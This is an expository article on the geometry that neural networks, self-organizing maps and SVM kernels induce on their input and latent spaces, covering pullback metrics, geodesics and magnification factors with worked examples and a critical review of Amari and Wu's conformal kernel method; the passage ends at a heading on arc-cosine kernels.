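# The Riemannian geometry of neural network feature maps and latent spaces: induced metrics, shortest paths and magnification factors

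## How a network induces a geometry: metric, magnification, shortest paths and curvature

The Riemannian geometry of a neural network describes how the network stretches and bends the space on which it acts. A neural network is a function with adjustable numerical parameters that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the one before. A list of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, so a network maps points from one space to another, moving some neighbouring points farther apart and others closer together. Riemannian geometry, which Bernhard Riemann introduced in the 1850s, studies spaces in which the rule for the length of a small step differs from place to place. A network gives such a rule, under which the length of a small step between two inputs is the distance between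 their outputs.

A feature map is the function that maps each input to the network's activations, its internal numbers, at some layer. In a classifier, the remaining layers turn those activations into one score per class, and the network assigns the input to the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the assigned class changes, where two classes tie for the highest score. This boundary is a curve in the plane if the input is two numbers, and a surface of hundreds or thousands of dimensions if the input is an image.

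An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses a data point to a short code, the decoder rebuilds the data point from the code, and training reduces the squared difference between the original and the copy. The codes fill a low-dimensional latent space, often with two dimensions if the aim is to plot the data. The variational autoencoder (VAE) adds probability to this design. *Latent Space Oddity* (Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg, 2017) uses it as the representative generative model. A VAE's encoder outputs a distribution over codes, its training pulls the codes towards a bell-shaped prior distribution around the origin, and its decoder outputs a mean and a spread for every number in the data point. Drawing a code from the prior and decoding it then produces new data. The spread also affects the geometry, but without it a decoder is an ordinary function from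 codes to data, and its outputs form a surface in data space.

### The induced metric

Let f be a smooth map, x a point in the space before it and δ a small step from x. Taylor's theorem gives

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ,

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of first derivatives of f at x. After the map, the step has become the vector Jδ, and its squared Euclidean length is

‖Jδ‖² = (Jδ)ᵀ(Jδ) = δᵀ(JᵀJ)δ.

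The map affects lengths only through the matrix G = JᵀJ, the induced metric, which much of the literature calls the pullback metric. G has one row and one column for each dimension of the map's input space, and it changes from point to point. It also determines angles, because two small steps δ₁ and δ₂ have the inner product δ₁ᵀGδ₂ after the map. Computing G requires only the derivatives of an existing network, with no further training. Hauberg (2025) notes in his textbook *Differential geometry for generative modeling* that a rotation R of the output space leaves G unchanged, since (RJ)ᵀ(RJ) = JᵀJ. Two networks whose activations differ only by a rotation therefore induce the same geometry.

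A small example shows every quantity at work. Take a decoder with two-number codes (a, b) and three-number data points:

f(a, b) = (a, b, a²).

Its outputs form a sheet bent into a trough, lowest along the line a = 0. The Jacobian has the columns (1, 0, 2a) and (0, 1, 0). Their dot products give a diagonal G with entries 1 + 4a² and 1. A step of 0.01 in b therefore has length 0.01 everywhere. A step of 0.01 in a has length 0.01 at the bottom of the trough, but about 0.0224 at a = 1, where the sheet is steep. (The exact distance between f(1, 0) and f(1.01, 0) is 0.0225. The small discrepancy is the error of the first-order expansion, and it vanishes as the step shrinks.)

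G is a Riemannian metric in the strict sense only if every non-zero step has positive length, which requires the columns of J to be linearly independent. In *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017) state that it is sufficient for a decoder to have a smooth, monotonic activation function (the nonlinear function inside each layer) and weight matrices of maximal rank. Even then, the surface may pass through itself, but this does not affect local measurements.

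### Lengths and shortest paths

The length of a longer path is the sum of its small steps. If c(t) is a path in the space before the map, with t running from 0 to 1 and velocity ċ, its length is

L = ∫₀¹ √(ċᵀGċ) dt.

A computer can approximate this length by cutting the path into short pieces, mapping the cut points through f and adding up the straight-line distances between their images. A geodesic is a path that is locally shortest under the induced metric, and the distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them. Several geodesics may join the same two points. On a sphere, for example, infinitely many equally short ones join the north pole to the south pole.

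Minimizing L directly is awkward, because a traveller can cover the same route at many different speeds without changing its length, so no minimum is ever isolated. The usual remedy is the curve energy,

E = ∫₀¹ ċᵀGċ dt.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives L² ≤ E, with equality only for a path of constant speed. The path of least energy is therefore a shortest path, traversed at constant speed. Shao and colleagues, unlike Hauberg, put a factor of ½ in front of the integral, which does not change the minimizing path.

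On the trough, consider the codes (0, 0) and (1, 1). The straight line between them in latent space is c(t) = (t, t). Its speed on the surface is √(2 + 4t²), which rises as the sheet gets steeper, and its length is about 1.798. Its energy is 10/3 ≈ 3.333, slightly more than its squared length of 3.232 because its speed varies. The geodesic has length 1.785 and energy 3.187. Halfway along, it passes near (0.61, 0.5), while the straight line passes through (0.5, 0.5). The geodesic bends visibly but is less than one percent shorter, so a clear difference in shape between pictures of geodesics and straight lines may correspond to a negligible difference in length.

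Geodesics also satisfy a differential equation whose coefficients, the Christoffel symbols, are computed from the derivatives of G. On the trough, the equation becomes b̈ = 0 and ä = −4aȧ²/(1 + 4a²), where dots denote derivatives in t. The coordinate b changes at a constant rate, while a changes more slowly as the sheet steepens. The derivatives of G involve second derivatives of the network, which take a lot of computation when the network is large, so practical methods mostly minimize the energy of a discretized path instead.

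### Magnification and direction

The magnification factor, or volume element, is √(det G). It is the factor by which the map scales the area or volume of a tiny region, and it equals the product of the singular values of J, which are the stretch factors along the map's principal directions. On the trough it is √(1 + 4a²), which is 1 at a = 0 and about 2.24 at a = 1. Integrating it over the latent square where both coordinates run from 0 to 1 gives the area of the corresponding piece of the sheet, about 1.48.

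Magnification matters when reading a latent plot as a map. In *Geometric Autoencoders*, Nazari, Damrich and Hamprecht (2023) trained an ordinary autoencoder on points from the land surface of the globe. In its two-dimensional latent space, North and South America each looked bigger than Eurasia and Africa combined. The reconstruction was still good because the decoder shrank the Americas back down. A heat map of det G shows this distortion, which is not visible in the latent plot alone.

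The determinant of G gives only one number per location, so it cannot show how stretching depends on direction. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues of G, which is a symmetric matrix, provide this information. The map turns a tiny circle of codes with radius r into an ellipse on the surface with half-axes r√λ₁ and r√λ₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the eigenvalues. At a = 1 on the trough, the eigenvalues are 5 and 1 and the eigenvectors point along a and b, so the circle stretches 2.24-fold along a and keeps its width along b. Nazari and colleagues instead draw the indicatrix, the set of codes that the map sends to unit distance from the centre, to first order. Its half-axes are 1/√λ, here 0.45 along a and 1 along b, so it is short in the direction in which the map stretches. On their globe, most of the ordinary autoencoder's indicatrices were elongated towards Europe, which means that the decoder contracted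 in that direction.

The magnification factor does not show how stretching varies with direction. A metric with eigenvalues 5 and 1 has the same magnification as one with both eigenvalues equal to √5, although the second stretches every direction by the same factor of about 1.5. With eigenvalues 100 and 0.01, the magnification is exactly 1, the same as for a map that preserves all lengths, yet steps in one direction grow tenfold and steps in the other shrink to a tenth. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, use a measure that captures such differences. In its simplest form it is 1 − √(λ_min/λ_max), which compares the least stretched direction with the most stretched. On the trough it is 0 at the bottom and 0.55 at a = 1.

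### Bent paths on a flat surface

Although magnification on the trough is uneven and its geodesics look bent in latent space, the trough has no intrinsic curvature, the kind that measurements within a surface can detect. It is like a sheet of paper bent without stretching. The bending changes no distance along the paper, so measurements within the sheet still give the geometry of a plane. Shao and colleagues give the extreme example of a sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll, which is highly nonlinear but has zero curvature.

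The trough unrolls in the same way. Replace a with the distance along the sheet from the bottom,

s(a) = (a/2)√(1 + 4a²) + ¼ arsinh(2a).

In the coordinates (s, b) the matrix G is the identity everywhere, so geodesics are straight lines. The code (1, 1) is at s ≈ 1.479 and b = 1, so by Pythagoras the geodesic has length √(1.479² + 1²) ≈ 1.785. The geodesic's midpoint is at s ≈ 0.739, which corresponds to a ≈ 0.61. Both the bend and the uneven magnification came from using a as a coordinate.

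No change of coordinates can do this for an intrinsically curved surface. If the third output is a² + b², the trough becomes a bowl, and a small circle drawn on the surface around its lowest point has a circumference shorter than 2π times its radius. At that point the Gaussian curvature reaches its maximum of 4 while the magnification reaches its minimum of 1, so high curvature does not imply high magnification.

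The distinction also matters when comparing networks. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino point out that a plane and a Swiss roll score as very different on standard measures of similarity between two sets of activations, even though all distances and angles measured along the two sheets are the same.

In higher dimensions curvature is costly to compute. The full description, the Riemann tensor, has d²(d² − 1)/12 independent components in d dimensions. For the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit in the MNIST benchmark that is over 31 billion. The Ricci scalar condenses them into one number, which measures how the volume of a tiny ball departs from its flat value, but it remains expensive and numerically delicate. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, therefore worked mostly with magnification. A version of their study appeared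 in 2026 as *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?*

### A metric on inputs or a metric on codes

Two lines of research use the formula G = JᵀJ. One uses a classifier's feature map to define a metric on input space, and the other uses a decoder to define a metric on latent space.

Input coordinates such as pixels have a meaning before any training, so the magnification factor at an image measures how strongly the feature map spreads out the neighbourhood of that image, in units that are the same for every network. In the simplest case, the inputs lie on a circle and G is a single number at each angle. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) includes a warm-up example of this kind, in which the trained classifier stretched the circle around its decision boundaries and the untrained network did not.

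Latent coordinates have no fixed meaning because, as Hauberg explains, they can be relabelled without changing the data the decoder produces. If h is any smooth invertible function with a smooth inverse, the decoder f∘h⁻¹ applied to the codes h(x) gives exactly the same output as f applied to x. If a second training run had found the same trough with the code 10a in place of a, the straight-line distance between the two example codes would rise from 1.41 to 10.05, and the magnification would fall to a tenth of its value everywhere. The geodesic would still have length 1.785, because its length depends only on the surface. For a decoder, then, geodesic distances describe the learned surface, while magnification describes one particular latent map, which is what a reader of the distorted globe needs to know.

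### Maps that lose dimensions, and maps with creases

Unlike most decoders, which map to a higher-dimensional space, feature maps often reduce the number of dimensions, and then G cannot have full rank. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues studied an image classifier with 3,072 input numbers and 512 units in its last hidden layer. At every image, at least 2,560 independent directions of change have zero length under the induced metric, because to first order they do not change that layer's activations. The metric is therefore degenerate, which means that det G is zero everywhere and two different inputs can be at distance zero.

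The trough shows the same thing if we keep only its third output, so that the map is (a, b) ↦ a². Now G is diagonal with entries 4a² and 0, and all codes with the same a are at distance zero from one another. One solution is to treat points at distance zero as a single point. The corresponding volume factor, which Zavatone-Veth and colleagues use, is the square root of the product of the non-zero eigenvalues, here 2|a|. It measures stretching only across the directions with non-zero eigenvalues, so it is not comparable at points where another eigenvalue drops to zero, as happens at a = 0. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) instead adds a small multiple εI of the identity matrix to G. Every direction then has some length, and moving in a direction that previously had zero length makes a path only slightly longer. The value of ε becomes part of the geometry because it determines how much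 length these movements add.

The map can also fail to be smooth. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network of such units is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides its input space into regions and is linear, up to a constant shift, inside each. J and G are then constant within a region and jump at its borders. In the worked example, a² can be replaced with a piecewise linear function that has slope 0.5 up to a = 0.5 and slope 1.5 beyond it, and that equals a² at 0, 0.5 and 1. The magnification is then 1.12 on the first strip and 1.80 on the second. The shortest path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of two straight segments that meet at the border between the strips, near (0.5, 0.38).

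Each region is flat, so the usual curvature formulas give zero wherever they apply. Any curvature of the whole must lie where regions meet, just as a cube's curvature is at its corners. The loss of smoothness affects magnification less, and Zavatone-Veth and colleagues could still plot it region by region for ReLU networks.

### The choice of ambient metric

All these lengths use Euclidean distance in the space f maps into, but other metrics can be chosen. If a matrix M defines lengths there, the induced metric becomes G = JᵀMJ. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* argues that activation space has no canonical metric of its own, so choosing one means choosing a map into a target space whose geometry one already trusts. The choice of metric can change both the geodesics and the magnification, even when f stays the same. If M weights the third coordinate of the trough by a factor w, for example,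 the diagonal entries of G are 1 + 4wa² and 1. With w = 0 the straight latent line is the geodesic, and with w = 4 the magnification at a = 1 rises from 2.24 to 4.12.

Inside a deep network, M can come from the later layers. If f applies f₁ and then f₂, the chain rule gives G = J₁ᵀ(J₂ᵀJ₂)J₁, so one can carry the output metric back layer by layer to any layer of interest.

Euclidean distance is the most common ambient metric, but it is known to match human perception of images poorly. Shifting a finely striped pattern by the width of one stripe changes nearly every pixel, yet a person would hardly notice. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) stresses that the induced metric inherits such faults. Measuring images by the features of a standard classifier has a different fault, because tiny, deliberately chosen perturbations can change those features greatly. In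 *Geometrically Enriched Latent Spaces*, Arvanitidis, Hauberg and Schölkopf encode domain knowledge in the ambient metric, so that shortest paths follow the data and also respect the designer's constraints.

The main alternative to Euclidean distance is the Fisher information metric, which applies when the map's output is a probability distribution. For a distribution p with parameters η it is the matrix

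F(η) = E[∇ log p (∇ log p)ᵀ],

where the gradient is with respect to η and the average runs over outcomes drawn from p. It measures how easily data could tell two neighbouring distributions apart. To second order, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p at η and p at η + δ, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, is ½δᵀFδ. Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues (2022), in *Pulling back information geometry*, use JᵀFJ as the metric on latent space, which extends the method to decoders that output letters or categories, where Euclidean distance between data points means little.

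For a normal distribution with a fixed spread, F is a constant multiple of the identity, so the two ambient metrics agree up to scale. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, F = 1/(p(1 − p)), which varies with p, so the metrics differ. Under F, a small change in p is about five times as long at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5, whereas its Euclidean length is the same at both.

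## Early magnification factors: topographic maps and support vector machines

The term "magnification factor" comes from the study of the brain. Neighbouring patches of the visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, so the cortex contains a map of the scene, but its scale varies from place to place. Far more neurons process the small region at the centre of gaze than a region of the same size at the edge of vision. Neuroscientists usually express the scale in millimetres of cortex per degree of visual angle. The somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, contains a similar map of the body.

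### Topographic maps of data

In 1982 Teuvo Kohonen introduced the self-organizing map (SOM), an algorithm that builds a map of this kind for any set of data points. The map has nodes at fixed positions on a lattice, usually two-dimensional, and each node has a reference vector, a point in data space that training moves. For every data point, the algorithm finds the winner, the node with the nearest reference vector. It then moves the winner's reference vector towards the data point, and those of nearby nodes on the lattice by smaller amounts. Nodes that are close on the lattice end up with similar reference vectors, so plotting each data point at its winning node gives a flat picture of high-dimensional data.

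The lattice of a self-organizing map (SOM) can hide clusters in the data. Training moves most reference vectors to places where data are dense, so a wide gap between two clusters may take up only a narrow strip of the lattice. Bishop, Svensén and Williams (1997) point out in *Magnification Factors for the SOM and GTM Algorithms* that well-separated clusters then look nearly uniform. In 1993, Alfred Ultsch addressed this problem by shading the lattice according to the distances between reference vectors. The shading only approximates the magnification factor, because the standard SOM assigns points in data space only to the lattice nodes, not to the positions between them. The map therefore has no derivatives from which to compute a Jacobian and an induced metric.

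Bishop and colleagues obtained a continuous map from the batch version of the SOM, which updates all reference vectors at once from the whole data set. Let xⱼ be the lattice position of node j, Nⱼ the number of data points it wins and mⱼ their mean. The neighbourhood function h(x, xⱼ) falls off with distance on the lattice. Each update sets every reference vector to a weighted average of the means mⱼ, and the formula for the weights makes sense at any position x, including positions between nodes:

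f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ(x) mⱼ, where wⱼ(x) = Nⱼ h(x, xⱼ) / Σₖ Nₖ h(x, xₖ).

At the nodes, f gives the reference vectors. Between them it gives a smooth surface if h is smooth, and G = JᵀJ follows by differentiation. If h is a Gaussian of width s, the Jacobian is

J = (1/s²) Σⱼ wⱼ mⱼ (xⱼ − x̄)ᵀ,

where x̄ is the weighted average of the node positions. The map therefore stretches most where neighbouring nodes have won very different data. Suppose that two nodes lie one unit apart on a one-dimensional lattice, that each wins the same number of points, and that the two means are a distance D apart. With s = 0.5, the stretch factor is D halfway between the nodes and 0.42D at either node. Ultsch's shading would give the whole gap one value.

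The second algorithm that Bishop and colleagues treat is their own generative topographic mapping (GTM), which they designed to replace the SOM. In a companion paper, *Magnification Factors for the GTM Algorithm*, they list the SOM's faults: it has no well-defined cost function, no guarantee that training converges or produces an ordered map, and no probability density for the data. The GTM starts from a continuous map,

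f(x) = W b(x),

where b(x) lists the heights at x of a fixed set of smooth bumps and W is a matrix of adjustable parameters. In the terms used for later generative models, f is a decoder with a fixed first layer and a trained linear second layer. The algorithm maps a fine lattice of latent points into data space and places a round Gaussian cloud at each image. Training adjusts W and the common width of the clouds to make the data as probable as possible. With B for the derivatives of b, the Jacobian is WB and the induced metric is G = BᵀWᵀWB.

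Bishop and colleagues first tried the GTM on 400 artificial points from two Gaussian clusters in the plane. The points looked much more evenly spread in latent space than in the original data. But a plot of √(det G) had a dark band of high magnification across the middle of the map, where the surface crossed the sparse region between the clusters.

Their real data came from two species of rock crab in the genus *Leptograpsus*, one orange and one blue. Preserved specimens lose their colour, so biologists wanted to tell the species apart by shape. The data set covers 200 crabs, 50 of each sex from each species, with five measurements per crab: frontal lip length, rear width, length along the midline, maximum carapace width and body length. Since all five grow with the size of the crab, Bishop and colleagues divided each crab's measurements by their average, which leaves only its proportions.

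Both the SOM and the GTM placed the two species in distinct clusters, with the surface stretched relatively strongly between them. Males and females separated partially within each cluster. Neither algorithm uses the species labels in training, so the labels are an independent check that the stretched region marks a real division. Bishop and colleagues also plotted the direction of the stretching by drawing the ellipse given by the eigenvalues of G at each point of a grid. They present all these results as plots and do not quantify how much larger the magnification is between the species than within them.

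High magnification can occur in regions that contain data as well as in empty ones. Tosi and Vellido (2012), in *Cartogram representation of the batch-SOM magnification factor*, trained a map with 20 × 20 nodes on 1,500 artificial points in three well-separated clusters. They then redrew the map as a cartogram, scaling each cell by its magnification factor, as some atlases scale countries by population. The narrow gaps between clusters became wide, but the stretched areas also contained the points farthest from their cluster centres. A stretched band on a map like that of the crabs may therefore mark a cluster boundary, but confirming this requires checking the data points.

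### Magnification exponents

Much of the SOM literature uses "magnification" for a different quantity, which relates the density of the map's nodes to the density of the data. *Winner-Relaxing Self-Organizing Maps* defines the local magnification as the number of reference vectors per unit volume of input space. Like the brain's magnification factor, this measures the amount of map per unit of stimulus. Bishop and colleagues instead measure data space per unit of map, so the two factors are inverses when the lattice and the data have the same number of dimensions. A region with many nodes has a high magnification in the first sense and a low √(det G).

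For maps of one-dimensional data onto a chain of nodes, the node density ρ often follows a power law in the data density P,

ρ ∝ P^α,

and α is the magnification exponent. Suppose that data are eight times as dense in one region as in another. With α = 0 the nodes would be equally dense in both regions, so the map would not have adapted to the data at all. With α = 1 the nodes would be eight times as dense in the first region, and every node would win the same share of the data, which maximizes the information that the winning node gives about the input. The standard SOM has α = 2/3, as Helge Ritter and Klaus Schulten derived in 1986. Its nodes are four times as dense in the first region, and each of them wins twice as many points as a node in the second region. In terms of the induced metric, the stretch factor √(det G) is a quarter as large there.

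The exponent depends on the training rule. Villmann and Claussen (2006), in *Magnification Control in Self-Organizing Maps and Neural Gas*, note that it falls to 1/3 when the neighbourhood becomes so narrow that neighbours no longer influence one another. One of the methods they review for controlling the exponent adds a term with strength κ to the update of the winning node, which changes the exponent to 2/(3 + κ). Training is stable only for κ between −1 and 1, so this method can reach exponents from 1/2 to 1. One application is satellite imagery, where a user may want to give rare types of ground cover more nodes than their frequency would produce.

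These laws do not apply to a map like that of the crabs. According to *Magnification Laws of Winner-Relaxing and Winner-Enhancing Kohonen Feature Maps*, in two or more dimensions the node density at a point generally also depends on the data density in neighbouring regions, so it cannot be calculated from P at that point alone. The induced metric can still be calculated, because it is computed from the trained map and requires no theory of how training produced that map.

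### The metric of a kernel

The same geometry applies to the input space of the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier from the 1990s. An SVM sends each input x through a fixed feature map φ into a feature space with many dimensions, where it separates two classes with a hyperplane. This flat boundary can correspond to a curved one in input space. Of the hyperplanes that separate the training examples, the SVM chooses the one with the widest margin, meaning the one farthest from the nearest examples on either side. Those nearest examples are called support vectors. They alone determine the hyperplane, so removing any other example and retraining would not change it. In versions that tolerate errors, examples inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary are also support vectors.

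The algorithm never needs φ(x) itself, only inner products between mapped points. A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that gives the inner product φ(x)·φ(x′) directly. The classifier's score for an input is

s(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b₀,

where the sum runs over the support vectors xᵢ, yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to class, and the weights aᵢ and the constant b₀ come from training. The sign of s(x) decides the class. For some kernels the feature space has infinitely many dimensions, so no computer could list the coordinates of φ(x), yet K remains a short formula.

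The induced metric also follows from K alone. Written out in coordinates, the kernel is

K(x, x′) = Σₐ φₐ(x) φₐ(x′).

Differentiating with respect to the i-th coordinate of x and then the j-th coordinate of x′ gives Σₐ (∂φₐ(x)/∂xᵢ)(∂φₐ(x′)/∂x′ⱼ). At x′ = x this sum is the inner product of columns i and j of the Jacobian of φ, which is an entry of G = JᵀJ. Therefore

gᵢⱼ(x) = ∂²K(x, x′)/∂xᵢ∂x′ⱼ, evaluated at x′ = x.

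Amari and Wu proved this formula in *Improving support vector machine classifiers by modifying kernel functions* (1999). In a note added in proof, they credit Christopher Burges with defining the same metric in a book chapter from the same year. A kernel also describes the geometry of infinitely wide neural networks with random weights, so the formula applies to them too.

For the Gaussian kernel of width σ,

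K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²),

the mixed second derivative is K times (δᵢⱼ/σ² − (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)/σ⁴), where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Setting x′ = x removes the second term and makes K equal to 1, so G is the identity matrix divided by σ². If σ = 0.4, each diagonal entry is 1/0.16 = 6.25. The kernel stretches every small step by √6.25 = 2.5, and in two dimensions it magnifies areas by 2.5² = 6.25, at every point and whatever the training data are.

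This metric is flat, although the surface curves through feature space. Since K(x, x) = 1, every mapped point lies on the unit sphere around the origin of feature space. The straight-line distance between two mapped points never exceeds √2, but path length along the surface has no limit. For σ = 0.4, two inputs one unit apart are 2.5 apart along the surface but only 1.38 apart in a straight line through feature space. Amari and Wu describe this combination as zero intrinsic curvature with non-zero embedding curvature, which the bent sheet of paper also has.

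Other kernels have uneven magnification before any training. *Input space versus feature space in kernel-based methods* (1999) uses polynomial kernels as its example. For the quadratic kernel (1 + x·x′)² the formula gives

G = 2(1 + ‖x‖²)I + 2xxᵀ.

In two dimensions the magnification factor is then 2√((1 + r²)(1 + 2r²)) at distance r from the origin, which is 2 at the origin and 4.90 at r = 1. The unevenness depends on where the origin of the coordinates happens to be and has nothing to do with the classes. (For kernels of this family Amari and Wu print a general formula with its derivatives evaluated at zero, which is correct only at the origin.)

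### Enlarging the boundary by design

Amari and Wu used the metric to improve the classifier. They reasoned that a kernel would separate the classes more widely if its magnification were higher near the decision boundary than elsewhere. A uniform increase would not help, because scaling the whole feature space by a constant leaves a maximum-margin boundary where it was. They built the enlargement into the kernel by hand. Much later, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues studied whether networks develop it in ordinary training.

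The obstacle is that nobody knows where the boundary is before training. Amari and Wu therefore train twice:

1. Train an SVM with an ordinary kernel K and note its support vectors, most of which lie near the boundary.
2. Replace K with K̃(x, x′) = c(x)c(x′)K(x, x′), where c is a positive function that is large near those support vectors, and train again on the same examples.

For c they chose a sum of Gaussian bumps of bandwidth τ, one centred on each support vector and weighted by its importance in the first SVM:

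c(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2τ²).

The new kernel corresponds to the feature map c(x)φ(x). Its derivative has two parts, one from the change in c and one from the change in φ. For a Gaussian kernel these parts are perpendicular, because φ(x) stays on a sphere and can only move at right angles to itself. The new metric is therefore

g̃ᵢⱼ = c² gᵢⱼ + (∂c/∂xᵢ)(∂c/∂xⱼ).

The first term stretches lengths equally in all directions. A change of metric that does only this is conformal, meaning that it preserves angles. The second term adds stretching along the gradient of c, so the method is only approximately conformal.

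The slope term is one reason why the bandwidth matters. Near a support vector that is far from all others, Amari and Wu find that the magnification in n dimensions at distance r is proportional to

exp(−nr²/2τ²) √(1 + σ²r²/τ⁴).

This expression is largest at the support vector if τ is at least σ/√n. If τ is smaller, the slopes are so steep that the maximum moves to a ring around the support vector. With σ = 0.4 and n = 2, the threshold is 0.283. At τ = 0.1, the ring has a radius of 0.066, and the magnification on it is 1.8 times that at the support vector.

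The other reason is coverage. At a distance of 0.3 from an isolated support vector, the formula gives 0.15 percent of the central magnification for τ = 0.1, 51 percent for τ = 0.25 and 77 percent for τ = 0.5. The narrowest bumps leave gaps along the boundary, while the widest enlarge nearly everything and so approach a uniform increase, which is useless. Amari and Wu recommend a bandwidth of about σ/√n as a compromise.

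Their derivation considers one support vector at a time. In a later analysis of the algorithm, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues explain that this requires the support vectors to be well separated and the bandwidth to be small enough that only one of them influences the metric at any point. Amari and Wu's own artificial test probably does not meet this condition. The first SVM had 24 support vectors in a square of side 2. Spread evenly, they would be only about 0.4 apart, and most crowd along the decision boundary, so bumps with a bandwidth near 0.28 overlap.

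### What the tests found

For the artificial test, Amari and Wu drew 100 random points from that square and divided them into two classes by the curve y = sin(πx). Because they knew the true boundary, they could measure the error exactly as the fraction of the square between the true boundary and the learned one. They set σ to 0.4, the value that worked best in the first round of training, so that a better kernel width could not account for any later improvement. For the second test, they classified breast tumours as malignant or benign using medical records from Wisconsin with nine attributes per case. They trained on 200 cases, tested on another 200 and set σ to 0.6.

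| Test | Bandwidth τ | Test error | Support vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine boundary | original kernel | 0.080 | 24 |
| | 0.1 | 0.072 | 54 |
| | 0.25 | 0.042 | 17 |
| | 0.5 | 0.077 | 22 |
| Breast cancer | original kernel | 9 of 200 | 42 |
| | 0.2 | 11 of 200 | 59 |
| | 0.3 | 7 of 200 | 34 |
| | 0.4 | 8 of 200 | 38 |

On the sine boundary, the error fell by nearly half at τ = 0.25, close to the recommended 0.283, and hardly changed at τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.5. Amari and Wu's plots of the new magnification factor agree with the coverage explanation. At τ = 0.1 the enlarged spots were isolated and did not cover the boundary, at τ = 0.25 the enlargement roughly followed the curve, and at τ = 0.5 it extended over the whole square. The number of support vectors more than doubled at τ = 0.1, to over half of the training set.

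The cancer result is much weaker, because a gain of two cases in 200 is too small to distinguish from luck. Even if the modified classifier corrected two of the nine errors and made no new ones, two changes would both go in the same direction half the time by chance. The recommended bandwidth for nine attributes is 0.6/√9 = 0.2, and at that value the method made two more errors than the original kernel. Amari and Wu found the better value, 0.3, by comparing errors on the test cases, which favours the method.

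The sine test shows a larger effect but uses a single random draw of 100 points. Amari and Wu acknowledge that the errors and the best bandwidth may vary between draws. They say the general pattern always holds, but they give no average over repeated draws. Their tests make it plausible that the placement of magnification affects a classifier, but cannot establish how large the benefit usually is or that the bandwidth rule achieves it.

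### Later versions and an independent comparison

The first problem to be fixed was that bumps add up where support vectors crowd together, which magnifies that part of the boundary too much. In *Conformal Transformation of Kernel Functions*, Wu and Amari (2002) dropped the weights aᵢ and gave each support vector its own bandwidth, based on its average squared distance to the nearest other support vectors, so that bumps are narrow in crowded places and wide in sparse ones. They also repeated the procedure, using each newly trained SVM to modify the kernel again. They tested Gaussian and polynomial kernels on two artificial data sets and found the method very effective, "especially for correcting bad kernels".

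Williams, Li and colleagues (2007), in *A geometric method to improve the performance of the support vector machine*, stopped using support vectors as a stand-in for the boundary. The first SVM's score s(x) is zero exactly on its boundary, so they set

c(x) = exp(−κ s(x)²),

with a single parameter κ, for which they recommend one divided by the largest absolute score among the training examples. This function equals 1 all along the learned boundary, with no gaps or crowded spots, and decreases as the score moves away from zero in either direction. Its slope on the boundary is zero, so with a Gaussian kernel the metric there does not change at all. The relative enlargement comes from shrinking the regions where the classifier is confident. Williams and colleagues report that the new method overcomes the "susceptibility" of the original.

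An independent comparison was less favourable. In *SVM imbalance correction by conformal kernel transformations*, Barbero Jiménez (2008) tested the methods of Amari and Wu and of Williams and colleagues, among others, on seven real data sets. He was mainly interested in problems where one class is much rarer than the other, so he measured error as one minus the geometric mean of the two classes' accuracies. He used the same Gaussian kernel width throughout, let both methods run repeatedly, and kept a transformation only if it improved accuracy on held-out examples.

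The ordinary SVM had the lowest error on four of the seven data sets. Amari and Wu's method greatly reduced the error on only one, a set of image segments, where it fell from 0.70 to 0.17. The original SVM had assigned almost everything in that set to the larger class. On sonar signals the method raised the error from 0.10 to 0.16, and on three data sets, including a different Wisconsin breast cancer set, the program rejected the transformation based on the held-out examples. The method of Williams and colleagues changed the kernel on only two data sets and slightly increased the error on both.

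Barbero Jiménez concludes that real improvements occur only when the initial kernel is poor, which fits Wu and Amari's remark about bad kernels. He also questions the support-vector versions' assumption that the positions of support vectors indicate where the boundary is. A Gaussian kernel's feature space is infinite-dimensional, so nearly all training examples may become support vectors, including those far from the boundary.

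The two-step method is still used, and *Conformal Transformation of Kernels* (2024) applies it to text classification. Choosing a better width is a simpler way to repair a poor kernel. On an artificial chequerboard with 20 examples of one class and 2,000 of the other, Amari and Wu's method reduced Barbero Jiménez's error measure from 0.69 to 0.16, and the best of the transformed kernels reached 0.15. A systematic search over the kernel width and the SVM's penalty for errors gave a more accurate boundary than any of the transformed kernels, but it took far more computation because it trained many SVMs.

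## Networks with random weights

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, usually drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Such a network already induces a metric on its inputs, so a pattern in a trained network's metric may come from learning or may have been present from the start. Distinguishing the two requires knowing the geometry of random networks.

### From a random layer to a kernel

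Consider one hidden layer of n units. Unit j computes ψ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), where ψ is the activation function, wⱼ the unit's weights and bⱼ its bias, a constant added to the weighted sum. If we divide all activations by √n, so that networks of different widths are comparable, the inner product of the activations for two inputs x and x′ is

(1/n) Σⱼ ψ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) ψ(wⱼ·x′ + bⱼ).

This is an average over units whose weights are independent draws from the same distribution. By the law of large numbers, it approaches the expected value as n grows:

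K(x, x′) = E[ψ(w·x + b) ψ(w·x′ + b)].

In the limit, every random draw of the weights gives the same inner products, so K is the layer's kernel. The formula for the metric of a kernel then gives

G = E[ψ′(z)² wwᵀ], where z = w·x + b.

Each unit stretches the input space only along its own weight vector, and only where its activation function has a slope.

### Arc-cosine kernels

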